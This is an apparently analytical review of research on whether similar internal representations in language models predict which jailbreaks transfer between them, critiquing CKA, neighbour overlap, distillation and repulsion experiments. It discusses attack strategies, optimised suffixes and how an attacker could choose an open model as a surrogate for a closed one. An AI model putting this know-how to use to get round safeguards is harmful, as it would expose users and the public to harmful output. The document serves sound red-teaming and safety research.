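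Gröger and colleagues applied this to the experiment behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, using 1,024 captioned images and all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. For each score, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

| Similarity score | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
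| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The global scores, which depend on all the inputs at once, lost most of their trend, while neighbour overlap kept nearly all of it. Global similarity no longer clearly grows with capability, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both kinds of score.

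The models increasingly agreed on which inputs were close to each other, but not on how close. The researchers measured this with a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs that are very close together, which makes it sensitive to exactly how close they are. Its raw scores were near 1 but fell to about 0 after calibration. Gröger and colleagues' narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods but not necessarily on a shared overall geometry.

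### Local agreement, or agreement without distances?

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and uses only the order of distances, while CKA is global and depends on their sizes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, from September 2026, argues that Gröger and colleagues changed both properties at once, so their comparison can't show which one matters.

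To separate the two, the paper introduces a global score that ignores distances. For each model, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both trees. The paper also defines stricter versions of this score and of neighbour overlap, in which a shared link counts for less if its length differs between the models. A tolerance sets how much less. At a tolerance of 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other counts for about 0.39 of a full match.

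On the same 204 pairs, tree overlap rose with capability much as neighbour overlap did, and the two had a correlation of 0.968. When distances also had to agree within a tolerance of 0.1, neighbour overlap fell to 39% of its original value and tree overlap to 35%. At a tolerance of 0.01, both fell to about 6%. Some loss is inevitable under a stricter rule, but the trend with capability also flattened. The paper concludes that the main distinction is between structure and distance, and that models converge on structure both locally and globally.

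The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues prove that these links make up at least half of every tree. In the vision and language models they studied, nearest-neighbour links accounted for about 88% of the links that the models' trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore largely another measure of nearest-neighbour agreement. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increased with model size.

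Shi and colleagues also question whether global convergence disappeared. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the pair of layers with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, even if the models match best at a different pair. A large model can therefore lose much of its score because one layer has a very high effective dimension. Across the first LLaMA models, calibration changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in CKA kept its original direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

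That seems right, although their explanation doesn't obviously account for the bias-corrected CKA in the table. Its chance level should be about zero at every layer, so calibration should have changed it little, yet its trend disappeared too.

*Back into Plato's Cave* repeated the neighbour-overlap comparison of images and text with a million samples instead of 1,024, and found that the trend with capability became much weaker at a fixed, small $k$. However, ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of inputs, while ten out of a million are the closest 0.001%, so the larger test measures agreement on much finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues found that overlap stays roughly stable if $k$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Vision and language models seem to agree on the broad neighbourhood of an input but much less on its closest neighbours.

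### Comparing language models with each other

These studies compare language models with vision or video models, but a red-teamer usually wants to compare two language models, which should be more alike. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) confirms that the trend in calibrated neighbour overlap continues in newer language models when the captions are informative enough. However, it also finds that vision and language models are still far less similar to each other than models of the same kind are.

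In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared 16 language models directly, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They ranked all pairs of sentences by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of web sentences, but only about 0.10 for pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 0.5%. Widening the neighbourhood to the nearest 20% raised the correlation to 0.31.

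This finding does not necessarily contradict the Aristotelian hypothesis, although it looks like the opposite. Gröger and colleagues asked whether agreement increases with capability, while Wu and Khosla asked how much agreement there is at each scale. Two models can also share a list of neighbours and still rank the distances within it differently. Some of the drop may be statistical, because correlations tend to fall when the data cover a narrow range.

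Wu and Khosla also tested what the agreement depends on by giving one model the original sentences and the other altered versions. Swapping who did what to whom made almost no difference, which suggests that much of the agreement on these sentences came from shared words. Changing negation reduced the agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. A harmful request and a harmless one can use nearly the same words, so two models could score as similar on a broad sample of text even if they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in different ways.

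The choice of similarity score can also change which models appear most alike. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found higher CKA among three models that generate text from left to right than between any of them and the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions. Neighbour overlap did not separate FLAN-T5 from the other three.

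### Similar representations, different answers

Even a reliable similarity score might not show that two models process a request in the same way. Usama and Chang (2026) examined this in *Convergence Without Understanding*, using 14 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 800 problems, split equally between school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday common sense. They recorded activations at the last token of each problem and averaged CKA over all 91 pairs of models.

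| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (at most 4 of the 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (at least 10 correct) | 0.830 |
| Hard mathematics problems | 0.76 |
| Easy mathematics problems | 0.89 |
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |

Overall, the models were more similar on problems they could not solve than on problems they could. One might expect the opposite if models converge because they are all learning to represent reality accurately. A separate comparison of two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters gave almost the same gap. Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems make models spread their attention more evenly over the text, which leaves less room for differences between them. Mathematics may be an exception because there are few correct ways to do a calculation, so models that succeed have to work similarly.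 They offered that explanation after seeing the result and have not tested it.

These are raw CKA scores on small sets of problems, where chance similarity is high. The sets differ in size, with 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones, but for noise at a width of 4,096 that would change CKA by only about 0.005, too little to explain a gap of 0.067. A difference in effective dimension might explain it. Neighbour overlap, which has a chance level of at most about 0.05, was also higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584), so the direction of the result probably holds.

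CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906), but this finding also needs recalculating before anyone relies on it. The number of problems in each group varied between model pairs, and CKA rises when there are fewer inputs. For noise at a width of 4,096, reducing the number of problems from 500 to 300 raises CKA from 0.89 to 0.93, nearly as large a difference as the one reported.

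The drop after the decision is much larger, and 89 of the 91 pairs had a gap of more than 0.40. Usama and Chang placed the decision at the layer where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. They conclude that models take in a problem similarly but work out their answers differently. Width can't explain the gap, since the same models are compared before and after the decision, but late layers could have a lower effective dimension and therefore a lower chance score. The paper also gives an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision.

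To test whether models use the information they share, the researchers trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers were correct, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in a first test and 5.5% in a larger one. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the probe barely beat guessing and a model could represent how likely it is to be right without using that to choose its answer.

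The models had a higher average CKA with random weights (0.864) than after training (0.612). Unrelated noise at a width of 4,096 would score 0.84 on 800 inputs, so the figure for untrained models could be mostly chance. But their neighbour overlap was also higher, at 0.592 compared with 0.435, and chance can't account for that. Random networks probably preserve some of the similarity already present in the text, such as shared words. A high score between trained models may partly reflect this similarity rather than anything both models learned.

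### Which similarity claims are still usable

Raw CKA is poor evidence for the first premise of the transfer argument unless the inputs greatly outnumber the effective dimensions or the researchers also report a shuffled baseline. Comparing raw scores is especially risky when the models differ in width, the test sets differ in size, or each score is the highest across many layers.

The soft-prompt experiments by Gupta and colleagues used only 100 passages and models at least 2,048 activations wide. Chance alone could produce high CKA scores under these conditions, so theirs need recalculating. Their cosine similarities are less prone to this problem, because unrelated directions have a cosine near zero at any large width.

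Neighbour overlap is still usable if researchers report $k$ and the number of inputs, and compare only scores with a similar ratio of $k$ to inputs. Angell and colleagues measure neighbour overlap on 10,000 prompts at one fixed relative depth, which avoids most of the problems with width and depth.

Recalculating is quick for anyone who still has the activations. On an older graphics card, Gröger and colleagues needed 20 milliseconds per pair of layers to calibrate CKA with 200 shuffles, and 52 milliseconds for neighbour overlap. For closed models, the retests support at most an extrapolation from open models, which is that a capable closed model probably groups ordinary inputs in broadly the same way.

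How useful agreement on neighbours is depends on the finding. Suppose a monitor labels a request as harmful when most of its nearest neighbours in a labelled collection are harmful. If two models agree on the neighbours, a developer can run the same collection through the second model and get the same labels. A linear probe borrowed from the first model might still fail on the second, because it also needs the directions and distances to match.

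## Jailbreaks tried across twenty open models

Angell and colleagues tested whether the same jailbreaks work on similar models, measuring similarity by neighbour overlap, which held up better than CKA in the retests. The title of their June 2025 version says that similarity and attack strength *predict* transfer. The final version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), makes the causal claim that jailbreaks transfer because models share representations, not because of incidental flaws. The evidence in both versions is a comparison of 20 models and an experiment that made pairs of models more alike.

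### Two million answers

The researchers used seven Llama models from Meta, seven Gemma models from Google and six Qwen models from Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. All 20 had some safety training.

Neither version tested a closed model as a target. An appendix to the 2025 version refers to "20 open-weight and black-box LLMs", but its list contains only models that anyone can download, and the 2026 abstract mentions only open-weight ones. The study used OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini only as the judge. Closed models are, however, the motivation for the study. Angell (2026) explained in a talk on the paper that an attacker may prefer to develop jailbreaks on an open model because more kinds of attack are possible there and the closed model's developer can't ban the attacker for trying.

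The jailbreaks came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts. Some strategies add a role or an appeal to authority to the request. Others encode it, impose odd formatting rules on the answer, or append near-nonsense strings that earlier researchers had optimised on other models. Nobody tailored the prompts to any of the 20 models, so the "source" in this part of the study is the model whose results the researchers use to predict the other's. The comparison measures whether two models share weaknesses, which is slightly different from whether an attack built for one also works on the other.

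Each model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of about two million answers. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). Angell and colleagues chose this judge because weaker judges often count an answer as a successful jailbreak when it neither refuses nor provides anything harmful.

If an attack's ten answers from a model score $s_1,\dots,s_{10}$, its strength on that model is the mean score, and its success is the best score:

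$$\mu=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}s_j,\qquad \delta=\max(s_1,\dots,s_{10}).$$

An attack that draws one fully harmful answer and nine refusals has a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. For nearly one prompt in five, scores for answers to the same prompt ranged from 0 to 1, and for about a quarter, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was at least 0.75. A researcher who collected only one answer per prompt would have misjudged many of these attacks.

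Even ten answers may be too few. An attack that works one time in 15 has only an even chance of working at least once in ten tries, so a recorded failure may mean that the attack is unreliable. Angell said in the talk that ten was "nowhere near enough". Follow-up work collected 10,000 answers per request without any jailbreak, and some requests produced a harmful answer only once in several thousand tries. At that rate, a widely used product would still produce harmful answers.

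### What the transfer AUROC measures

For each pair of models, the researchers measured how well an attack's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target model. They counted an attack as successful if its best score on the target was at least 0.5. Their measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random attack that failed on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than guessing, and 1 means that every successful attack was stronger on the source than every failed one.

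The AUROC is easy to mistake for a success rate. Consider four attacks and two possible targets:

| Attack | Strength on source | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | succeeds | succeeds |
| B | 0.6 | fails | fails |
| C | 0.3 | fails | succeeds |
| D | 0.1 | fails | succeeds |

Only one of the four attacks succeeds on X, but it is also the strongest on the source, so the AUROC is 1. Three attacks succeed on Y. One of them, A, is stronger on the source than the failed attack B, but the other two, C and D, are weaker than B, so the AUROC is one third. Someone who tried only the attacks with a strength of at least 0.5 would still do equally well against both targets, with one success in two attempts.

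The difference is larger when success rates are low, and Angell said the rates in this study were "actually pretty low". Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks work on a target and the AUROC is about 0.9. A cutoff on source strength might then keep 40 of the 50 successes and 140 of the 950 failures, so only 40 of the 180 attacks kept, or 22%, would work on the target.

Two unrelated models would probably also score above 0.5. Some strategies are more effective than others, and most models firmly refuse some requests while many will answer others. The same prompts will therefore tend to do better on both models, regardless of what the models have in common. Ranking attacks within a single strategy, or on a single request, would remove much of this effect and show more clearly what a particular pair shares.

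The researchers average over both directions, which also hides any asymmetry within a pair. A pair with an AUROC of 0.95 one way and 0.65 the other gets 0.80, the same as a pair with 0.80 both ways.

### Similar pairs always shared weaknesses

The neighbour scores, computed from each harmless prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, rarely exceeded 0.5. In the researchers' version of the measure, a score of 0.5 means that two models share about 67 of the 100 neighbours on average, compared with about one by chance.

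No pair of models with high similarity had a low AUROC. AUROC varied much more among pairs with low similarity, and for some of them a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other very well. Angell described the overall relation as a loose correlation.

On this evidence, jailbreaks seem very likely to transfer between models with a high similarity score, but a low score doesn't rule transfer out. The proof by Gupta and colleagues gives one reason why: two networks that compute the same function are vulnerable to the same inputs, even if their neighbour score is 0.

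There is also a problem with calling similar representations sufficient for jailbreaks to transfer. An audience member at the talk suggested comparing a Llama model before and after refusal training, since the two versions would represent harmless prompts almost identically but refuse very different requests. Angell agreed that one could construct such a counterexample. The study could not have found one because every model in its sample had safety training.

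Angell defended the harmless prompts by arguing that they make the test harder. A link between how models represent ordinary requests and which jailbreaks work on them would be more surprising than a link based on harmful requests. This is a fair point about the correlation, but it doesn't address the objection about refusal training.

The sample is also smaller than the 380 pairs Angell and colleagues refer to, because that figure counts each pair twice. Both the similarity and the averaged AUROC are the same in either order, so there are 190 distinct points. Each model contributes to 19 of them, so one unusual model could shift a large part of the plot. Models from the same family also tended to be more similar, so the high end of the plot partly reflects comparisons within families.

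That overlap makes it hard to rule out safety training as the cause, as the 2026 version tries to do. A developer is likely to use similar safety data and methods for several of its models. Those models could share a weakness because of that training and have similar representations because of everything else they share. This would produce the same correlation as if the similar representations had caused the shared weakness.

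When the researchers kept only models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relation became tighter and roughly linear. They interpret this as a sign that the relation strengthens with scale, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis might suggest. Only six models are that large (three 70-billion-parameter Llamas, two Qwens and one Gemma), and they form 15 distinct pairs, four of them within a family. Because these pairs reuse the same six models, they are weak evidence of a trend with scale. Dropping the small models might also have tightened the relation by removing models that give poor answers even when they comply.

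The choice of layer probably made the result look stronger too. The researchers chose 80% depth because it gave the best predictions, and the layer was the only setting Angell remembered them varying. If they chose the depth using the same jailbreak results they then plotted, the relation would look stronger than it would on new models. They could avoid this by choosing the depth using ten of the models and plotting the results for the other ten, although that would leave only 45 pairs.

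### Personas and ciphers

Angell and colleagues report that persona-style attacks, which use a role or a plausible reason to get the model to comply, transferred between models far more often than ciphers, which disguise the text of the request. They consider this consistent with their theory, because an attack in natural language can exploit the representations that models share, while a cipher relies on quirks of one model.

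Part of the difference may arise simply because a cipher works only if the model can decode the request and answer it usefully. In an example from Angell's talk, a model received a request with its vowels removed, misunderstood it and gave harmless advice on something else. The judge would correctly record a failure, but the model's safeguards didn't cause it. Whether a cipher transfers will often depend on whether the second model can read it.

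Differences in ability could also affect the main comparison. Two models of similar ability will tend to decode the same ciphers and give useful answers to the same requests, which would raise their AUROC. If equally able models also have more similar representations, that similarity would predict transfer without causing it. The researchers could check for this by leaving out the ciphers or comparing only models with similar scores on ordinary tests.

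Angell suspects that jailbreaks work through several mechanisms, which might be why nobody has found a single cause. Optimised suffixes seem to work partly by suppressing the refusal direction, while personas may make a model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be harmless. If so, one similarity score is unlikely to predict every kind of transfer equally well. Some persona attacks also don't transfer widely. One well-known role-play jailbreak worked very well on only about three to six of the 20 models.

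### Making a student resemble its teacher

Angell acknowledged in the talk that similarity might only be a proxy for the real cause of transfer. To test this, the researchers tried to make two models more similar and see whether transfer increased. They used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). The teacher's answers in the training data were all to harmless requests. The researchers also included some of the student's own refusals, because without them this kind of training badly weakens a model's safeguards.

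In three pairs, they distilled a model from one family into a model from another. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. Distillation within a family barely changed similarity, perhaps because those models had already learned from the same data or from one another.

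Transfer from student to teacher increased in all three pairs. This time the researchers selected the attacks that were strong on the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher, which is closer to what an attacker would care about. The average increased at every strength cutoff they tried, from 0.5 to 0.9. For the original 10,329 prompts, Angell called the improvement "a little bit marginal", although it was greater in the pair with the largest models.

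The average could rise only because a different set of prompts was now strong on the student. Neither the teacher nor the original prompts had changed, so each of those prompts worked on the teacher as well as before, apart from random variation between answers. The 2025 version describes the rise as jailbreaks that "become more effective on the teacher", which can't be right for the original prompts.

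Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student and 40 of them work on the teacher. If training makes the student resist 30 of the other 60, 70 strong prompts remain, and the same 40 still work on the teacher. The transfer rate rises from 40% to 57%. A prompt's success on the student now better predicts its success on the teacher, which helps an attacker decide what to try, but the teacher is no more vulnerable to any given prompt.

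The role-play jailbreak had an average strength of nearly 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B and was much weaker on Llama-3.1 8B. After the researchers distilled Llama into Qwen, Qwen resisted it far better. Some of the 313 prompts that use this strategy must therefore have dropped out of the strong set, which would raise the measured transfer rate if they also failed on Llama.

The source of the new resistance is unclear. A listener asked whether the student had learned it from the teacher or whether any further training would have had the same effect, and Angell said the evidence couldn't separate the two. The student's own refusals might also have contributed. Training a second student on the same refusals, but with harmless answers from a different teacher, would be a useful control.

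New attacks provide better evidence. The researchers optimised attacks against each student before and after distillation, then tried both sets on the teacher. Attacks optimised against the distilled students transferred better in all three pairs and at every cutoff. According to Angell, the gain was small for the smallest models but reached about 50% or more in relative terms for the larger ones. The attack text differed between the two sets, so distillation may have produced attacks that worked on the teacher where the earlier ones failed. But the comparison still covers only attacks that were strong on the student, and rests on three pairs, one training setup and one type of optimised attack.

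### Similar representations or similar answers?

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce its teacher's responses, which also changes the student's representations. The experiment therefore made the models more alike in both their representations and their responses. Either change could explain why the new attacks transferred better.

Similar answers are a plausible explanation for the transfer because jailbreaks are inputs, and the theorem by Gupta and colleagues requires only that two models' outputs match for inputs to transfer. Real student and teacher models don't agree that closely, but if distillation brings their outputs closer on the relevant prompts, transfer should improve even if their internal representations don't match.

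The timing also raises doubts about whether shared representations cause transfer. Similarity levelled off early in training, but transfer kept improving. Angell and colleagues measured similarity at one layer, and they suggest the curves differ because transfer depends on the whole model. That may be right, but transfer would also keep improving if it depended on the student's answers and those were still becoming more like the teacher's.

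Even the similarity score may partly reflect the models' answers. The researchers took activations four-fifths of the way through the layers, at the end of the marker that opens the model's turn. Because the model is about to start writing, those activations probably contain a lot of information about how its answer will begin. Two models could then group prompts alike partly because they are about to respond to them similarly.

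The best argument for shared representations is that the student never saw how the teacher responds to a jailbreak, so it couldn't have copied the teacher's weaknesses directly. Something must have carried over from harmless requests to harmful ones, and representations used for both would explain this. But harmless answers can also teach general habits, such as how readily to adopt a role or how literally to follow formatting rules. Many jailbreaks exploit these habits, so a student that imitated the teacher's habits could also acquire some of its weaknesses.

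The researchers could test these explanations with data similar to what they have. For each of the 190 pairs, they could measure how similarly the models answer harmless prompts and check whether neighbour overlap predicts transfer better than answer similarity alone. Within-family distillation, which barely changed representational similarity, offers another test. If it made the student's answers more like the teacher's and attacks then transferred better, similar answers would be the more likely cause.

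Outsiders can collect a closed model's answers but can't measure its representations, so it matters which explanation is right. If transfer depends on similar answers, they could estimate which open model is the best stand-in for a closed one using those answers. But a shared jailbreak would then be poor evidence that the two models fail for the same internal reason. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that agreement between two models' predictions is not enough to justify applying an explanation of an open model's internals to a closed one.

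## Similarity within and across model families

In the study by Angell and colleagues, the most similar pairs of models often came from the same developer, so the overall correlation mixes comparisons within and across families. Wertheizer and colleagues separated the two and found that more similar models shared more attacks within a family but fewer across families.

For closed models, results across families are usually more relevant, because the closed target tends to come from a different developer than the open model a red-teamer can study. Google is an exception, since it develops both the open Gemma models and the closed Gemini models. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found that attacks trained on an open model often work better within that model's family than outside it, and that attacks trained on Gemma carried over to Gemini.

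### Opposite signs

Wertheizer and colleagues began with 20 open models, most of them with about 7 billion parameters. On each source model, they optimised a string of text to append to each of 100 harmful requests, then tried the same requests and strings on the other models. They used an automated judge to decide which answers were harmful. For each pair of models, they averaged the success rate over both directions of transfer and compared it with the models' similarity on harmful prompts.

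They report Spearman rank correlations, which are +1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Similarity measure | Within families | Across families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| Variance explained | +0.72 | −0.51 |
| RSA | +0.74 | −0.69 |
| Distance ratio | +0.57 | −0.30 |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in one model's activations that a linear map can predict from another's. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Wu and Khosla used, ranks pairs of prompts by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. The distance ratio compares how well each model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

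The correlations cover 13 of the 20 models. Of the model pairs, 26 are within families: 15 among six Mistral models, ten among five models in a Llama group, and one between Qwen and Yi. The other 52 pairs cross families.

Taken literally, the right-hand column tells a red-teamer to study the open model least like the closed target. But both signs can appear even if similarity has no effect on attacks. Suppose there are three families, and an attack's success depends only on the target: 50% on any model in family A, 10% in family B and 6% in family C. The models in A are nearly identical to each other and unlike the rest, while B and C are fairly similar. Averaging both directions gives these invented figures:

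| Pair | Similarity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Two A models | 0.99 | 50% |
| Two B models | 0.93 | 10% |
| Two C models | 0.90 | 6% |
| A and B | 0.10 | 30% |
| A and C | 0.12 | 28% |
| B and C | 0.75 | 8% |

The two rankings agree among the three pairs within families (correlation +1), but one is the reverse of the other among the three pairs across families (correlation −1).

### Easy and hard targets

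NeuralChat, a Mistral model, gave harmful answers to between 60 and 82% of the attacks from each source model, while Llama-3 never went above 1%. Attacks developed on Mistral-7B and on Llama-2 both succeeded against NeuralChat 72% of the time, although its representational similarity (RSA) score was 0.96 with Mistral-7B and only 0.09 with Llama-2.

Most of the Mistral models are easy to attack. They also closely resemble each other, but their RSA scores with the Llama group, Qwen and Yi are only 0.08 to 0.14. Of the 52 cross-family pairs, 42 include a Mistral model, and attacks on these pairs succeed 27% of the time on average. The other ten pair a Llama-group model with Qwen or Yi and have high RSA scores, from 0.72 to 0.84, but these models resist most attacks, and the average success rate is 8%. This difference between the two sets of pairs is enough to produce a negative correlation between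 similarity and attack success.

A red-teamer with one closed model in mind needs a different comparison, because the target's general weakness is the same whichever source they choose. The full results in the paper's appendix make it possible to hold the target fixed and ask whether attacks from its relatives do better than attacks from strangers:

| Target models | Attacks from the same family | Attacks from the other two families |
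|---|---|---|
| Six Mistral models | 48% | 44% |
| Five models in the Llama group | 8% | 9% |
| Qwen and Yi | 17% | 10% |

Attacks transfer barely better between models in the same family than between models in different families. About half of the four-point advantage among the Mistral models comes from Starling and OpenChat, which have an RSA score of 1.00 with each other and share more attacks than any other pair. In the Llama group, attacks from the same family did slightly worse than attacks from other families. The gap for Qwen and Yi is larger but is based on a single pair of models. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the transfer of safety probes depended more on the particular source and target than on whether they shared a family.

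### How far to trust the +0.91

The easy Mistral targets also account for much of the correlation within families. All 15 Mistral pairs had higher average success (about 30 to 76%) than any of the other 11 pairs (1 to 19%). They also seem to have had higher CKA, since every Mistral pair rounds to 1.00, while scores in the Llama group go as low as 0.92, and Qwen and Yi score 0.95. If the Mistral pairs take the top 15 places in both rankings and the order is otherwise random, the expected correlation is still 0.73.

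Getting from 0.73 to 0.91 requires some agreement within the families too. But CKA rounds to 1.00 for every Mistral pair, so their ranking depends on differences that two decimal places don't show. The RSA scores vary more. Solar is the least similar to the other Mistral models by RSA, and pairs with Solar fill the four lowest places for attack success. The near-identical Starling and OpenChat rank highest. Among the nine remaining Mistral pairs, attack success shows no upward trend with similarity.

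The choice of models also matters. Wertheizer and colleagues define a family by shared architecture or ancestry, but they also require its members to have similar representations, and they then correlate that similarity with transfer. They put Baichuan2 in the Llama group because its representations were close to those of the Llama models, although it doesn't descend from them. Baichuan2's RSA score with Yi (0.84) is higher than its score with any model in that group. They left out Gemma and DeepSeek because neither resembled the models it is usually grouped with, and Phi-2 because its width differs from the others'. Falcon, StableLM and InternLM2 belong to none of the three families.

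The most questionable exclusion is Hermes-2, another Mistral model. Including it gives 32 pairs within families and lowers the correlation to +0.78. The researchers dropped it because its transfer was lopsided. Attacks made on Hermes-2 succeeded on Zephyr 58% of the time, but the reverse rate was only 11%. Yet they kept NeuralChat and Solar, where the rates are 74% in one direction and 18% in the other.

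Hermes-2 is also the most informative model in the set. Its RSA scores with five of its relatives are between 0.95 and 0.97, but no source jailbroke it more than 19% of the time. This result is close to the counterexample Angell's listener proposed, in which two models represent prompts almost identically but refuse different things.

The CKA scores are hard to check. The paper doesn't state how many prompts went into each one, and it uses the standard estimator with no shuffled baseline or other correction for chance. Chance can't have inflated every score badly, because Gemma and Phi-2 scored only 0.02, but the inflation could differ between models. The reported significance (p < 0.001) also deserves some caution, since the 26 pairs reuse the same 13 models.

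Both figures mostly reflect which models were easy to break. The +0.91 is therefore weak evidence that similarity predicts transfer within a family, and the −0.34 is equally weak evidence that similarity predicts less transfer across families.

### Pushing representations apart

An experiment could still show that geometry carries the transfer. If attacks cross between models because the models represent harmful prompts alike, then making one model represent those prompts differently should stop the attacks. Wertheizer and colleagues tried this by training a small set of extra weights on each of five models. They compared the model being trained with a second, unchanged model called the anchor, usually from another family, and minimised a sum of five terms:

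$$\mathcal L=\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CKA}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{direction}}+\delta\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{text}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{activations}}+\varepsilon\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{outputs}}.$$

The first term is the CKA between the two models at the middle layer, so lowering it makes their representations less similar. The next two terms train the model to refuse. $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{direction}}$ rewards activations that point along the model's own refusal direction, and $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{text}}$ trains the model on written refusals. The last two terms keep the model's activations and predicted next tokens close to those of the original model, mainly on harmless prompts. Training used 30 harmful prompts and no attack strings.

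The researchers then tried 2,000 attacks from 20 source models. After training, at most 1.1% of the transferred attacks succeeded on any of the five models. Mistral's rate fell from 36% to 1.1%, but the other four started between 1.1% and 2.9%, so only Mistral had much transfer to prevent. In one of the paper's comparisons, the success rate on Llama-3, as measured by the automated judge, rose slightly from 2.5% to 2.9%. It fell below the starting rate only after human reviewers discarded answers that looked harmful but were useless, such as a description of an imaginary mind-reading machine.

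The Mistral result is large, but the full method also trains the model to refuse. The paper's ablations, which change one term at a time, help to separate the two:

| Training on Mistral | Transferred attacks that succeed | Change in refusals of harmless requests | CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.1% | +4 points | 0.28 |
| No repulsion | 0% | +32 points | 0.58 |
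| Twice the repulsion | 0.5% | +49 points | 0.20 |
| No refusal direction | 0% | +30 points | 0.61 |
| No refusal text | 6% | +5 points | 0.67 |

With repulsion switched off, none of the transferred attacks succeeded, even though the model stayed about twice as similar to the anchor as under the full method. Repulsion was therefore not needed to stop the attacks. Its clearest benefit was reducing needless refusals, and the researchers call it a "containment mechanism". Of the changes in the table, only removing the refusal text let a noticeable share of attacks through again.

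Repulsion alone might be sufficient. Without the refusal text, attack success was 6%, far below the original 36%, and either the repulsion or the refusal direction could have caused the drop. A run with repulsion alone would settle this. The paper reports that training with repulsion alone cut attack success to near zero but garbled the model's harmless answers. However, the run it cites as an example is the one without repulsion, in which only 0.1% of answers were garbled. Near-zero attack success would also be weak evidence if the model garbled its answers, because the judge counts a garbled answer as a failed attack.

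It is also unclear how much repulsion some of the models received. The paper says that a typical training step included only one or two harmful prompts, with a minimum of two enforced. With exactly two prompts, CKA is always 1. Subtracting the mean leaves two vectors, $v$ and $-v$, so each model's table of dot products is

$$\lVert v\rVert^2\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The models can differ only by a scale factor, which CKA ignores. The score is therefore constant and has no gradient, so those steps applied no repulsion. On Mistral, the researchers applied the repulsion to harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, which gave it more prompts to compare, and CKA with the anchor fell. On the other four models they applied it only to harmful prompts, so many steps may have had no effect on the geometry.

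If attacks transfer because models have similar geometry, attacks from the models that the trained model has moved furthest from should weaken most. When the researchers pushed Mistral away from Qwen, the success rate of Qwen's attacks fell from 47% to 1%. But the rate for attacks from Zephyr, a close relative of Mistral, also fell, from 45% to 0%, and no source stayed above 3%. A general increase in refusals would produce the same uniform drop, but with every rate so close to zero, there is little variation left for either explanation to account for.

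New attacks were much more successful than the borrowed ones. When the researchers optimised strings directly on the trained Mistral, 40% succeeded, compared with 76% before training. An attack that rewords the request succeeded 58% of the time both before and after. The training mainly stopped old strings from working and left much of the underlying weakness in place. This fits the shared-geometry account, but optimised strings may be so fragile that most further training breaks them. Training Mistral for equally long on harmless text, with no refusals and no repulsion, would be a useful control.

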